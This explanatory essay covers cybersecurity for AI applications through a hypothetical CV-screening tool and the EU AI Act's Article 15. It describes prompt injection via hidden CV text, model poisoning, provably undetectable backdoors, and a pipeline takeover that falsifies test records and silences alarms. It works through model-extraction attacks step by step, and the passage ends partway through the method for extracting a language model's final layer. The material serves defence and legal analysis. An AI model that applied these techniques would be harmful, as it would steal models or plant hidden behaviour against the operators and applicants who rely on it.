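# Cybersecurity of AI applications: model extraction, tampering and resilience to faults

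## The parts of an AI application and the ways each can fail

An AI application (an "AI system" in European law) is a model together with the software, data, configuration and hardware through which people use it. The model is the learned part and consists mostly of numbers called weights, which a training program adjusts over a very large number of examples until the outputs are useful. An AI application needs the same protection as any web service, against problems such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers, but the model brings further weaknesses. An outsider may be able to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers. A few altered numbers in a file, or a defective chip, can change what the application decides without crashing it.

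In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a small software company wants to sell a tool that screens CVs. It downloads an open-weight language model (one whose developer has published the weights) and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on a few thousand CVs that experienced recruiters have scored. Employers upload applications and get back a score from 0 to 100 with a short justification. Under the EU AI Act, the company is the provider because it develops the system and puts it on the market, and each employer is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that employment is one of the fields in which the Act classes systems as high-risk if they could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. High-risk systems fall under the security requirements of Article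 15.

### One CV on its way to a score

A recruiter uploads a warehouse manager's CV as a PDF through the application's interface, in this case a web page. A small program then extracts the text. Even at this early stage, the program may drop a column or pick up words in white type that the recruiter never sees.

The next part is the configuration. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft European standard on cybersecurity for AI systems, uses this term for the parameters, system prompts, execution settings and integration settings that influence a model's behaviour. A system prompt is a plain-language instruction that the software places before every request. In the CV tool, it instructs the model to score each applicant against the job description and give no weight to age. The configuration also holds a cut-off score, say 60, below which an applicant does not appear on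 the shortlist. Anyone who can raise the cut-off to 80 can change the outcome for hundreds of people without access to the model.

The application then fetches the job description and the employer's hiring criteria from a database (retrieval-augmented generation) and joins them with the system prompt and the CV into one long text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US standards institute NIST, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. The model receives the CV in the same text as the provider's instructions, and prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in data such as the CV.

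Software then cuts the text into short pieces called tokens, turns each into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through many layers of multiplications with the weights. This produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the score and the justification are complete.

The application also depends on serving software and accelerator chips. The serving software loads the weights, queues requests from many customers and stores intermediate results to avoid recomputing them. If customers share that store, text from one employer's request can leak into another employer's answer. The accelerator chips, usually graphics processors, do the multiplications and hold a working copy of the weights in their own memory. A change to this copy alters the scores even if the file on disk is intact.

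The output checks come last. A few lines of code confirm that the answer contains a number between 0 and 100 and that the justification contains nothing offensive. These checks catch a garbled answer but not a wrong score within that range. If the sound model would have given the warehouse manager 78 and the AI application now gives 41, the answer passes the checks, the cut-off removes the manager from the list, and the recruiter has no reason to look.

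### Where the weights came from

Someone could have changed the model at any step on its way to the server. A developer whom the company has never met trained it on a mass of text written by strangers, much of it from the open internet. The company downloaded it from a model hub, a public site where developers post their models. Many models circulate without a cryptographic signature, so the company often cannot verify that the file is the one the developer released. The company then fine-tuned the model on scored CVs and may have stored the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* that a model can appear harmless at full precision and behave differently once its precision is reduced. Finally, an automated script installed a package containing the weights,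 a settings file, the tokeniser that splits up the text, and sometimes code for the loading software to run.

Batzolis and colleagues divide this history into 32 stages in four layers: data, model, distribution and application. A new stage begins wherever there is a material change in who has access, what is exposed or how it can be reached. The map synthesizes earlier frameworks rather than counting incidents, and the exact number of stages is not important. The divisions are still useful because attacks at different stages can need different defences. For example, protecting the fine-tuning from a recruiter who scores CVs dishonestly does not protect the download from a thief who takes over the developer's hub account, or vice versa.

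The tools that run the pipeline may be the most attractive target, because a single break-in can disable both the protections and the means of noticing that they are off. In a hypothetical example from Batzolis and colleagues, an attacker who controls the automation inserts a poisoned model, edits the test records so that the model seems to have passed, switches off the output filters and silences the alarms. Feedback on the model's output is another way in. If the company trains next year's version on recruiters' corrections, anyone who can influence those corrections can also influence the new model.

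### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers group possible losses under three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The draft European standard takes its definitions of these from an older international standard. Confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people or processes. Integrity means accuracy and completeness. Availability means that an authorised user can reach and use the system on demand.

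Anyone can download the CV tool's base model, but the fine-tuned weights, the system prompt and the applicants' documents are confidential. Confidentiality fails if a competitor opens a customer account, submits thousands of invented CVs and reconstructs the scoring from the answers. System prompts leak so readily that *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) advises developers to assume that they can be recovered and never to keep secrets in them.

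Integrity fails if an intruder edits the weights so that graduates of one college lose ten points. The service's speed and tone don't change. Availability fails if someone floods the tool with very large documents on the last day of a hiring round and recruiters can't get scores.

Protecting one of the three properties can weaken another. A tool that shuts down whenever its model file fails a check protects integrity but reduces availability. The three properties also do not cover everything that matters to an applicant. A model that learned from biased recruiters to mark women down may still be secret, unaltered and always online. This is one reason Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add fairness, safety and accountability to the list.

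### What an attacker may have

How much damage an attacker can do depends largely on where the attacker stands.

| Access | Who might have it in the CV tool | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | A customer with an account; in part, an applicant | Collecting answers, crafting misleading CVs, overloading the service |
| The weights | Anyone, for the base model; a thief, for the fine-tuned one | Running a private copy and experimenting on it without limits or logs |
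| A place in the supply chain | A model publisher, a data supplier, the maintainer of a software library | Changing the model or its software before the company receives it |
| Access to the machine | An administrator, an intruder, staff of the data centre | Changing weights, configuration or logs while the tool is in service |

Applicants submit a document and usually don't see a score, so they cannot experiment on the tool. But they control text that the model will process, a capability that NIST lists separately as resource control.

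Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system, which is separate from how much access the attacker has. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the whole system, in a black-box attack little or nothing beyond its answers, and in a gray-box attack something in between. A tool built on an open-weight model is exposed to gray-box attacks from the start, because an attacker who guesses the base model knows its architecture and has weights similar to the tool's. NIST also notes that misleading inputs that researchers developed on open models have worked against closed ones.

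Attackers can also move from one row of the table to another. Model extraction gives an attacker who has only query access something close to possession of the weights, often in preparation for a further attack. It is therefore optimistic to assess a product as if attackers will have only query access throughout its life.

### Fault, error and failure

An AI application can fail because of an accident or an attack. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines terms that cover both. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state, which includes its stored data and physical condition, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error.

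Suppose a stray particle strikes a memory chip and flips one bit of one weight. The strike is the fault and the wrong weight is the error. The error is latent until a mechanism detects it, and it may stay harmless for months because the weight hardly matters for most CVs. Then the warehouse manager's CV arrives, the error spreads through the later layers, and the tool outputs 41 instead of 78. This wrong output is the failure, and it is unsignalled because no warning accompanies it. The tool's failure is in turn an external fault for the employer's hiring process, which rejects a suitable person.

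If an intruder flips the same bit, the error and the failure are the same. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, including whether a fault arises in development or in use, in hardware or in software, and with or without malice, and they find 31 plausible combinations. They write that "a malicious external fault is an attack." They call any internal fault that lets an external one do harm a vulnerability, and they compare an intrusion attempt with radiation that gets through for lack of shielding. By that reasoning, memory without error correction and a model file without a signature are both vulnerabilities. The downloaded model also fits their scheme, as an off-the-shelf component that may contain unknown faults and come with an incomplete specification.

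Using a common scheme for faults and attacks has limits. Particles strike at random, whereas an attacker looks for the weight that will do the most harm and a time when nobody is watching, so a measured fault rate can't be used to estimate the risk of attack. Nolte and colleagues also read Article 15 of the EU AI Act as separating the two, with unintentional causes falling under robustness and deliberate ones under cybersecurity.

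A second difficulty, particular to learned models, is knowing which outputs are wrong. To call 41 a failure, someone must know that 78 was correct, and no document states the right score for each CV. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledged that failures can be open to dispute and may take judgement to identify. This is a minor concern for a payroll program, because anyone can redo the sum.

### Why a changed model can pass for the original

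If the company had written its tool as ordinary code, a reviewer could find the line that sets a requirement such as a forklift licence, and compare two versions to see who had changed it. The fine-tuned model contains no such line. Its handling of forklift licences depends on a great many weights acting together, and comparing two weight files shows which numbers differ but not what the difference does. A cryptographic fingerprint can confirm that a file matches the published one, but a file from a dishonest publisher would also pass this check. A virus scanner doesn't help much either, since, as *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) observes, attacks of this kind modify the model's behaviour, whereas older supply-chain attacks planted executable malware.

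Testing can fail to reveal a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this and gives the example of a hypothetical bank that lets an outside firm train its loan classifier. The firm plants a backdoor and sells applicants tiny changes to their details that guarantee approval. One of the paper's constructions works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The altered model gives a different answer only when the input carries a valid signature, hidden in small details such as the last digits of the loan amount. Nobody can forge a signature without the secret key, so a tester with query access cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree.

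That result applies to testers who can only query the model. For certain simple networks with at most one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues also hid a backdoor from an inspector who has every weight and all the training data. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed procedure and tampers only with the random numbers that start it. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, so an inspector with unlimited computing power could still find the backdoor.

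*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that a trainer can plant a backdoor in one class of deep networks that no test can reliably detect, even with unlimited computing power. The first layer of these networks is a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input values to *m*. The trainer chooses the matrix so that it maps a secret vector **z** almost to zero. For any input **x**, the quite different input **x** + **z** then produces almost the same output. Without **z**, no efficient method can find a pair of inputs that comes anywhere near as close. The statistical distributions of the honest and tampered models are so similar that no test can tell them apart with an advantage above roughly √(*m*/*n*). This bound is not always tiny, since hundredfold compression gives 0.1 before logarithmic factors, which make it somewhat larger.

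The theorem itself does not apply to the CV tool, because language models learn their first layer instead of freezing it at random. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models, but with cryptographic machinery that Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical. Cruder backdoors may well be detectable, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect existing statistical defences to expose many of those that attackers plant through poisoned data. So the company has no particular reason to think its downloaded model contains a backdoor, but it also has no test that could rule one out. NIST advises treating the model as an untrusted component and building the application so that a bad output can do only limited harm. For the CV tool, that could mean having a recruiter also read a sample of the applications below the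 cut-off.

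## What the EU AI Act requires against faults and against attackers

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will oblige providers of high-risk systems, such as the CV-screening company, to protect them against both faults, such as those caused by a stray particle, and attackers. The AI Act Service Desk publishes the official text as *Article 15*. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle.

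The Act defines neither "consistently" nor "lifecycle". Nolte and colleagues suggest that variance could measure consistency, so a system whose accuracy barely changes from month to month would count as consistent. Low variance alone can't be enough, since a CV tool that always misjudges warehouse managers also has low variance.

Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other performance metrics. Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them, according to the consolidated text that the law firm Osborne Clarke published as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An employer who buys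 the CV tool should therefore be able to read how well it handles bad scans.

Such a figure depends on how the provider measures accuracy. Researchers usually measure robustness as the drop in accuracy from clean to disturbed inputs. Suppose the tool comes within five points of an expert's score on 90 of 100 clean CVs but only 70 of 100 badly scanned ones, a drop of 20. If the company counts only whether each applicant lands on the correct side of the cut-off, the drop might be only three. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can look more robust under some metrics than under others, and they want standards to govern the choice of metric.

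### Paragraph 4: errors, faults and inconsistencies

Under paragraph 4, a high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those that come from interaction with people or other systems. In the CV tool, this would cover a flipped bit, a column that the text extractor drops, and an employer's database that starts sending dates in another format.

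The provider must take technical and organisational measures. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) notes that Recital 75, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, gives the example of technical solutions that prevent or minimise harmful behaviour. Under paragraph 4, the provider "may" use redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, but could meet the duty some other way.

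Paragraph 4 also covers systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. The provider must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation, and must mitigate any such feedback loop. A CV tool that updated its weights every night from recruiters' corrections would clearly fall under this rule. The case of a tool that the company retrains once a year is less clear. Nolte and colleagues read the rule as aimed at models that learn continuously, but they add that feedback loops in other systems may still breach paragraph 1 if they reduce accuracy. The company therefore cannot rely on annual retraining to avoid the duty.

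Paragraph 4 does not list the faults to expect or set a tolerable failure rate. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds this generality consistent with a law that must cover every kind of AI system, but concludes that standards must supply the missing details.

### Paragraph 5: attackers

Paragraph 5 requires resilience against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. For AI-specific vulnerabilities, the paragraph names five kinds of threat:

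- **Data poisoning.** A recruiter scores CVs dishonestly to skew the fine-tuning.
- **Model poisoning.** A thief takes over the developer's hub account and swaps the base model before the company downloads it.
- **Adversarial examples or model evasion.** An applicant words a CV so that the unaltered model misjudges it.
- **Confidentiality attacks.** A competitor reconstructs the scoring from the tool's answers.
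- **Model flaws.** The Act gives no definition, and the meaning is in dispute.

The provider's measures must, where appropriate, "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks. The Act does not explain how responding differs from resolving. In ordinary usage, the company would respond to a poisoned training set by taking the tool offline and resolve the problem by retraining on clean data. Detection and recovery matter because no provider can promise that prevention has succeeded, as the work on undetectable backdoors shows.

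Recital 76 covers a wider range of targets, including the system's other digital assets and the underlying computing infrastructure as well as training data and trained models. Under the recital, providers should take suitable measures, "such as security controls", and consider that infrastructure where appropriate. Recitals are not strictly binding, but they guide the interpretation of the articles, and the wording of this one differs from paragraph 5 in two places where the difference could matter.

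Interpretations of Article 15 differ on whether it covers copying a model. A competitor who reconstructs the CV tool's scoring alters neither its outputs nor its performance, so the opening sentence of paragraph 5 does not obviously apply. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) accordingly reads Article 15 as a rule about how systems behave under interference, not about theft or copying of the model. Nolte and colleagues include the theft of weights. The text supports their reading for copying through queries, because paragraph 5 lists confidentiality attacks and Recital 76 also covers attempts to compromise a system's "security properties". The case is weaker for copying the weights from a server, since that attack doesn't exploit the model.

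Recital 76 also differs from the article in referring to "malicious" third parties rather than "unauthorised" ones. A well-meaning security researcher who probes the CV tool without permission is unauthorised but not malicious. Only the article is binding, so the company must protect the tool against the researcher too. The article's rule is also more workable, because software can check permissions but not motives. Neither wording fits a company administrator who changes the cut-off out of spite, because that person has authorised access and is arguably not a third party.

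*Regulating AI Agents* also criticises the list of threats. The list covers tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points, whereas an attacker who hijacks an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps) may combine harmless-looking actions into a harmful result. The criticism is fair as a point about guidance, but it does not show that such attacks fall outside the law, because the list is not exhaustive and the general duty in paragraph 5 applies to any system vulnerability.

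Nolte and colleagues infer from the list that a provider must assess each component separately and then combine the results. Separate assessment could miss the white-on-white text in a CV, because the extractor is designed to pick up every word and the model is designed to follow instructions. The weakness appears only when the company joins them, so the combined assessment also has to examine how they work together. Nolte and colleagues recognise this difficulty and call for a formal description of the whole evaluation, including how components depend on one another.

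### The same flipped bit under two paragraphs

Nolte and colleagues point out that Article 15 separates accidents from attacks, which EU law had treated as one subject. The EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines cybersecurity as the activities needed to protect networks, information systems and people from cyberthreats. It counts any event that could cause damage as a cyberthreat, whether or not anyone intended it. The EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines treated resilience to attack as part of technical robustness, and it stayed there until the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act moved it to cybersecurity.

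Nolte and colleagues call the division artificial, but engineers make a similar one. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (Ludvigsen, 2025) defines security as keeping systems from failing because of adversaries, and safety as keeping them from failing for any other reason. The division causes problems mainly where the AI Act relies on Cybersecurity Act certificates. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, such a certificate can create a presumption that a system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, even though the two laws use "cybersecurity" in different senses. The presumption extends only as far as the certificate covers those requirements, which limits the problem.

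When a flipped bit turns the warehouse manager's 78 into a 41, the paragraph that applies depends on what flipped it. If it was radiation, paragraph 4 applies, and the company should have made the tool as resilient as possible, using organisational as well as technical measures. If it was an intruder, paragraph 5 applies, and the company should have used technical solutions appropriate to the risk. The wrong weight, the wrong score and the lost job are the same in both cases. The company may never find out which paragraph applied, because an integrity check can detect that a number has changed but not who or what changed it.

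A company designing the tool can largely ignore the boundary between faults and attacks, because error-correcting memory and regular comparison of the weights with a stored fingerprint help against both. The comparison is less reliable against an intruder, who may be able to replace the fingerprint too. The company would also be unwise to rely on the boundary as a legal defence. The wording of paragraph 4 does not exclude faults caused on purpose, so a regulator could argue that an attack breached both paragraphs.

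The boundary between faults and attacks matters for paperwork. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, added a cross-reference to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. A high-risk system that fulfils the conditions in that law counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Under *Recital 77*, on the AI Act Service Desk, the requirements on robustness and accuracy still apply. The company could therefore use this route for a bit flip caused by the intruder, but would have to deal with one caused by radiation separately.

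### Whether the duty against faults is stricter

Paragraph 4, on faults, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", while paragraph 5, on attackers, requires only that they be "resilient". Nolte and colleagues conclude that the duty against faults is stricter. They suggest this is because faults are mostly within the provider's control and outside attackers are not.

The drafting history allows the opposite reading. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes the earlier draft, which required systems to be "resilient as regards errors, faults or inconsistencies" without qualification. Legislators may have added "as possible" to soften a duty that nobody could fully meet. The argument from control is not decisive either, because the company cannot control the cosmic rays that cause some faults but can choose to check the signatures on its model files for tampering.

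Other articles further narrow the gap between the two duties. Article 8 ties both to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9 requires risk management to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, but allows a residual risk that the provider judges acceptable. It also calls for a balance between requirements. A small company could run the CV model on three separate machines and compare the answers, but "as resilient as possible" probably does not oblige it to do so for every applicant. The difference in wording is weak evidence for spending less on protection against attackers than on protection against accidents.

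### Model flaws and organisational measures

"Model flaws" has no established meaning in machine-learning research. In software, a flaw is usually a bug that a programmer introduced by mistake. The other items in paragraph 5's list instead exploit normal properties of a model that works as intended. Nolte and colleagues propose reading the term as flaws that enable someone to exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), which derives a catalogue of risks from the Act, similarly lists "exploitation of model flaws" as a separate risk.

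Suppose the CV model gives ten extra points to any CV written in capital letters. Nobody planted this flaw, and no attack is under way. The flaw reduces accuracy from the start, but on the proposed reading paragraph 5 also covers it, because an applicant who discovers it can use it. That result is sensible, but the definition is somewhat circular because it explains one undefined term by another. It also gives a provider no method for finding such flaws before an applicant does.

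Paragraph 4 also requires organisational measures, such as training, rules about who may do what, and the division of responsibility, whereas paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. Nolte and colleagues contrast paragraph 5 with the EU's data protection regulation and its NIS 2 Directive on network security, which both require organisational measures for cybersecurity. They find it unclear whether the AI Act implicitly includes such measures. They think Article 26(1) lessens the problem because it obliges deployers to take technical and organisational measures to use a system according to its instructions.

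That is only a partial answer, because an employer can control which recruiters have accounts but not which of the company's engineers may release new weights. Article 17 gives a better answer. It requires every provider to run a quality management system that ensures compliance with the whole Act. The system must include procedures for managing modifications and an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff. An engineer's unreviewed change to the weights would be hard to reconcile with those requirements. The omission in paragraph 5 looks more like untidy drafting than permission to leave out organisational security.

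### A test for AI-specific vulnerabilities

Paragraph 5 distinguishes "system vulnerabilities" from "AI specific vulnerabilities" without defining either. Nolte and colleagues treat AI-specific vulnerabilities as a subset of system vulnerabilities. They propose identifying this subset with a thought experiment that replaces the AI model with a non-AI model, meaning one that follows rules written by human experts. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is AI-specific.

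The test works well for a poisoned training set. If experts had written the CV tool's rules by hand (five points for a forklift licence, ten for supervising a team), a dishonest recruiter would have no training data to corrupt, so the vulnerability is AI-specific. But the badly protected folder through which the recruiter reached the data would still exist, so one incident can involve both an AI-specific vulnerability and an ordinary one.

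A stolen administrator password is also easy to classify. The vulnerability is not AI-specific, because the thief could edit hand-written rules just as well as weights. The consequences still differ, because a colleague could spot a changed rule by reading it but could not spot a changed weight that way. The test sorts vulnerabilities by their origin, not by how much harm they can do or how hard they are to notice.

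It is harder to classify the vulnerability that a hostile model file exploits. Some file formats can carry program code that runs when the software loads the model. Replacing the model with rules would remove that file, but if the company stored its rules in the same format, an attacker could hide code there too. It therefore seems more accurate to call unsafe loading an ordinary software vulnerability that is common in AI applications. A backdoor in the weights themselves is AI-specific however the rules are stored.

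The test works less well for threats that the Act itself lists. A competitor could submit invented CVs to a rule-based tool and work out the rules, probably more easily than they could imitate a language model. An applicant could fool a rule that counts keywords by adding keywords in white type. Applied strictly, the test would therefore exclude some confidentiality attacks and some evasion from the AI-specific group, where paragraph 5 expressly puts them. The test would fit the Act better if it covered any weakness that the learned model creates, or makes substantially worse or harder to find. Applying this looser version would require judgement, which the original was meant to avoid.

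Misclassifying an attack as ordinary or AI-specific does limited harm, because the general duty in Article 15(5) covers a stolen password as well as a poisoned data set, and Recital 76 extends to ordinary infrastructure. The classification mainly affects whether the provider must also consider measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for the attack.

### Who must comply, and from when

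Article 16 places the duty on the provider, here the software company. An employer must follow the instructions for use, and it takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on the tool. The developer of the base model does not become responsible under Article 15 just because someone builds a high-risk system on its model. But Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. It is unclear how a written agreement would work for a company that downloaded its model from a hub and never contacted the developer.

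Article 15 does not yet apply. The July 2026 amendment postponed it without changing its wording. The law firm Cooley says the main reason for the delay for stand-alone systems is that harmonised standards were late.

| Systems or models | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, education or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
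| High-risk systems embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices or toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) lists machinery among the products with an August 2028 deadline, but the amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act's annex where Article 15 does not apply directly. The Commission is to write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery rules instead. For other regulated products, it must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it may limit how Article 15 applies in those cases.

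The exception for older systems may matter more than the postponement. If the company puts its CV tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if the tool's design changes significantly on or after that date. Cooley explains that the company could also keep supplying copies of the unchanged tool. Replacing the base model might well count as a significant change and correcting a typo in the system prompt would not, but the text in the Official Journal of the European Union doesn't settle the cases in between. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. A version sold to a city council could therefore become subject to Article 15 while an identical one sold to a supermarket remained exempt.

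### Article 55: protecting the most capable models

A different rule already applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. General-purpose models can perform many tasks, including ones they were not specifically trained for. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55(1)(d), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 55*, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

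Article 15 concerns a finished system and chiefly how it behaves under attack. Article 55 covers the protection of the model itself, and *Recital 115*, published on the AI Act Service Desk, mentions model theft, unauthorised releases and the circumvention of safety measures. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets through operational security, specific policies, and digital and physical access controls. These include organisational measures, which paragraph 5 of Article 15 does not mention.

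Recital 115 also treats "accidental model leakage" as a cybersecurity matter, such as when an engineer uploads the weights to a public folder by mistake. The distinction by intent that Nolte and colleagues find in Article 15 therefore does not hold throughout the Act. They are right, however, that Article 55 has no equivalent of Article 15(4). It requires developers to protect a systemic-risk model against theft, but not to make it withstand noisy data or unfamiliar inputs. Whoever builds a high-risk system with the model is responsible for that.

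The change from "appropriate" in Article 15 to "adequate" in Article 55 probably means little. Nolte and colleagues consider whether "adequate" sets a lower minimum, which might suit models with too many uses for anyone to assess every risk. But they observe that the French, German, Italian and Spanish versions each use one word for both, and Recital 115 uses both English words in the same sentence. All language versions of an EU law have equal authority, so a distinction found in only some of them is a weak basis for two standards of protection.

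If the CV tool's base model is large enough to pose systemic risk, Article 55 required its developer to protect the weights from theft until it published them. The company's fine-tuned weights are still secret and worth stealing, but Article 55 does not protect them unless the company itself counts as the provider of a systemic-risk model. If it does not, their protection under the Act depends on what "confidentiality attacks" in Article 15 covers.

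## Reconstructing a model from its answers

Article 15 of the EU AI Act lists "confidentiality attacks", which include model extraction. The attacker sends queries to a model and uses the answers to reconstruct the model or its abilities, without having to break in. An attacker targeting the CV tool needs only a customer account to start. An intruder who copies the weight file from a server gets all the weights, whereas a customer has to infer the model from its answers. How much the customer can reconstruct depends on the kind of model and how much each answer reveals.

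### What counts as a copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four goals of model extraction. The strictest is exact extraction, which means copying the model's architecture and weights. For many common networks, an attacker can't do this from answers alone. Suppose one unit in a network doubles its input and the next layer triples the result. In an otherwise identical network, the unit leaves its input unchanged and the next layer multiplies it by six. Both networks give the same answer to every query, so an attacker can't tell from the answers which one produced them.

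Functionally equivalent extraction is the strictest goal an attacker can achieve from a model's answers. The copy's output must match the original's on every possible input, though its weights may differ. Fidelity extraction requires a match only on the inputs the attacker cares about, including those the original gets wrong. Task-accuracy extraction requires only that the copy perform the task about as well as the original, and the copy need not repeat the original's mistakes.

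A competitor who wants a product to sell needs task accuracy and has no use for the CV tool's hypothetical bonus for capital letters. Someone who wants to sell applicants wordings that fool the tool needs fidelity, because the copy must reproduce that bonus to reveal it. Jagielski and colleagues call the first motive theft and the second reconnaissance.

Attackers who train a copy on a model's answers can match the original only to a limited degree. Jagielski and colleagues measured this limit on a small classifier of clothing images, assuming the attacker even has the original's training data. The copies agreed with the original on about 93% of test images, 67% of images altered to mislead it and 60% of random images. Training starts from random weights and shuffles the examples, so two runs on identical data produce models that classify borderline cases differently. Using the same starting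 weights and example order barely raised agreement on the test images, but raised it to about 74% on the altered images and 66% on the random ones. Some disagreement remained because the arithmetic on graphics processors also varies slightly from run to run.

An attacker who wants functional equivalence has to calculate the weights instead. No efficient method can do this for every network. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some networks return zero on all but a tiny share of inputs, which an attacker can find only by trial and error. For images with 256 brightness levels, a network just 30 neurons wide can require about 256^10 queries, a number with 25 digits. Practical attacks work because ordinary trained models rarely behave this way.

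### Three queries for three unknowns

The simplest target is logistic regression, a model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and converts the total *t* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−*t*). *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker can recover such a model by solving linear equations.

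As an example, a much simpler CV tool takes two numbers, years of supervising experience (*x*₁) and years out of work (*x*₂), and outputs the probability that an applicant is suitable. Its weights are 2 and −1 and its bias is 0.5. A competitor who knows the form of the model but not its weights or bias submits three invented CVs. For each CV, taking the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), undoes the conversion to a probability and leaves a linear equation.

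| Query (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Probability returned | Logarithm of the odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | bias = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | weight 1 + bias = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | weight 2 + bias = −0.5 |

Subtracting the bias gives weights of 2 and −1. A model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 queries are enough, provided that each adds new information. The size of the training set makes no difference, so an attacker could copy a 100-input model with 101 queries even if a company had spent years collecting ten million scored CVs to train it.

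Tramèr and colleagues tested the idea on commercial services, using models they had trained in their own accounts. They copied a classifier of handwritten digits on Amazon's service with 650 queries, in 70 seconds, for 7 cents. A model that predicted income took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents, partly because Amazon transformed the inputs first and the attackers had to work out how. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. For a small neural network with 2,225 unknowns, the equations cannot be solved directly, but a numerical search using 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs.

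A simple model is still exposed if it answers only yes or no. Suppose the two-number tool says yes whenever the probability exceeds 0.5. It accepts (0, 0) and rejects (0, 1), so the competitor repeatedly halves the interval containing the change and finds that the answer flips at (0, 0.5). A similar search between (0, 1) and (1, 1) finds a flip at (0.25, 1). The weighted total must be zero at both points, which fixes the weights and the bias in the ratio 2 : −1 : 0.5. The competitor can now predict every yes and no, though not the probabilities. Ten halvings locate each flip to within a thousandth, so the attack takes a little over twenty queries instead of three.

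### The last layer of a language model

A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can solve for all of them this way. But its last step is linear. Having processed the text, the model holds a list of *h* numbers called the hidden vector, **g**. It multiplies this by a matrix **W** to get one raw score, or logit, for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary:

**z** = **Wg**

The matrix is tall and narrow because a vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while the hidden width *h* is usually a few thousand. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this shape to extract part of several commercial models.

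In a toy model with three tokens and a hidden width of two, the third token's score might be the sum of the other two for every prompt. Someone who collects a hundred answers will notice that each contains only two independent numbers, and can conclude that the hidden vector has two entries without seeing it.

The general argument is the same. The scores from *n* prompts form the columns of a matrix **Q** = **WH**, where the columns of **H** are the hidden vectors. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, and the rank of **Q** cannot exceed *h*. Once *n* passes *h*, the rank normally stays at *h*.

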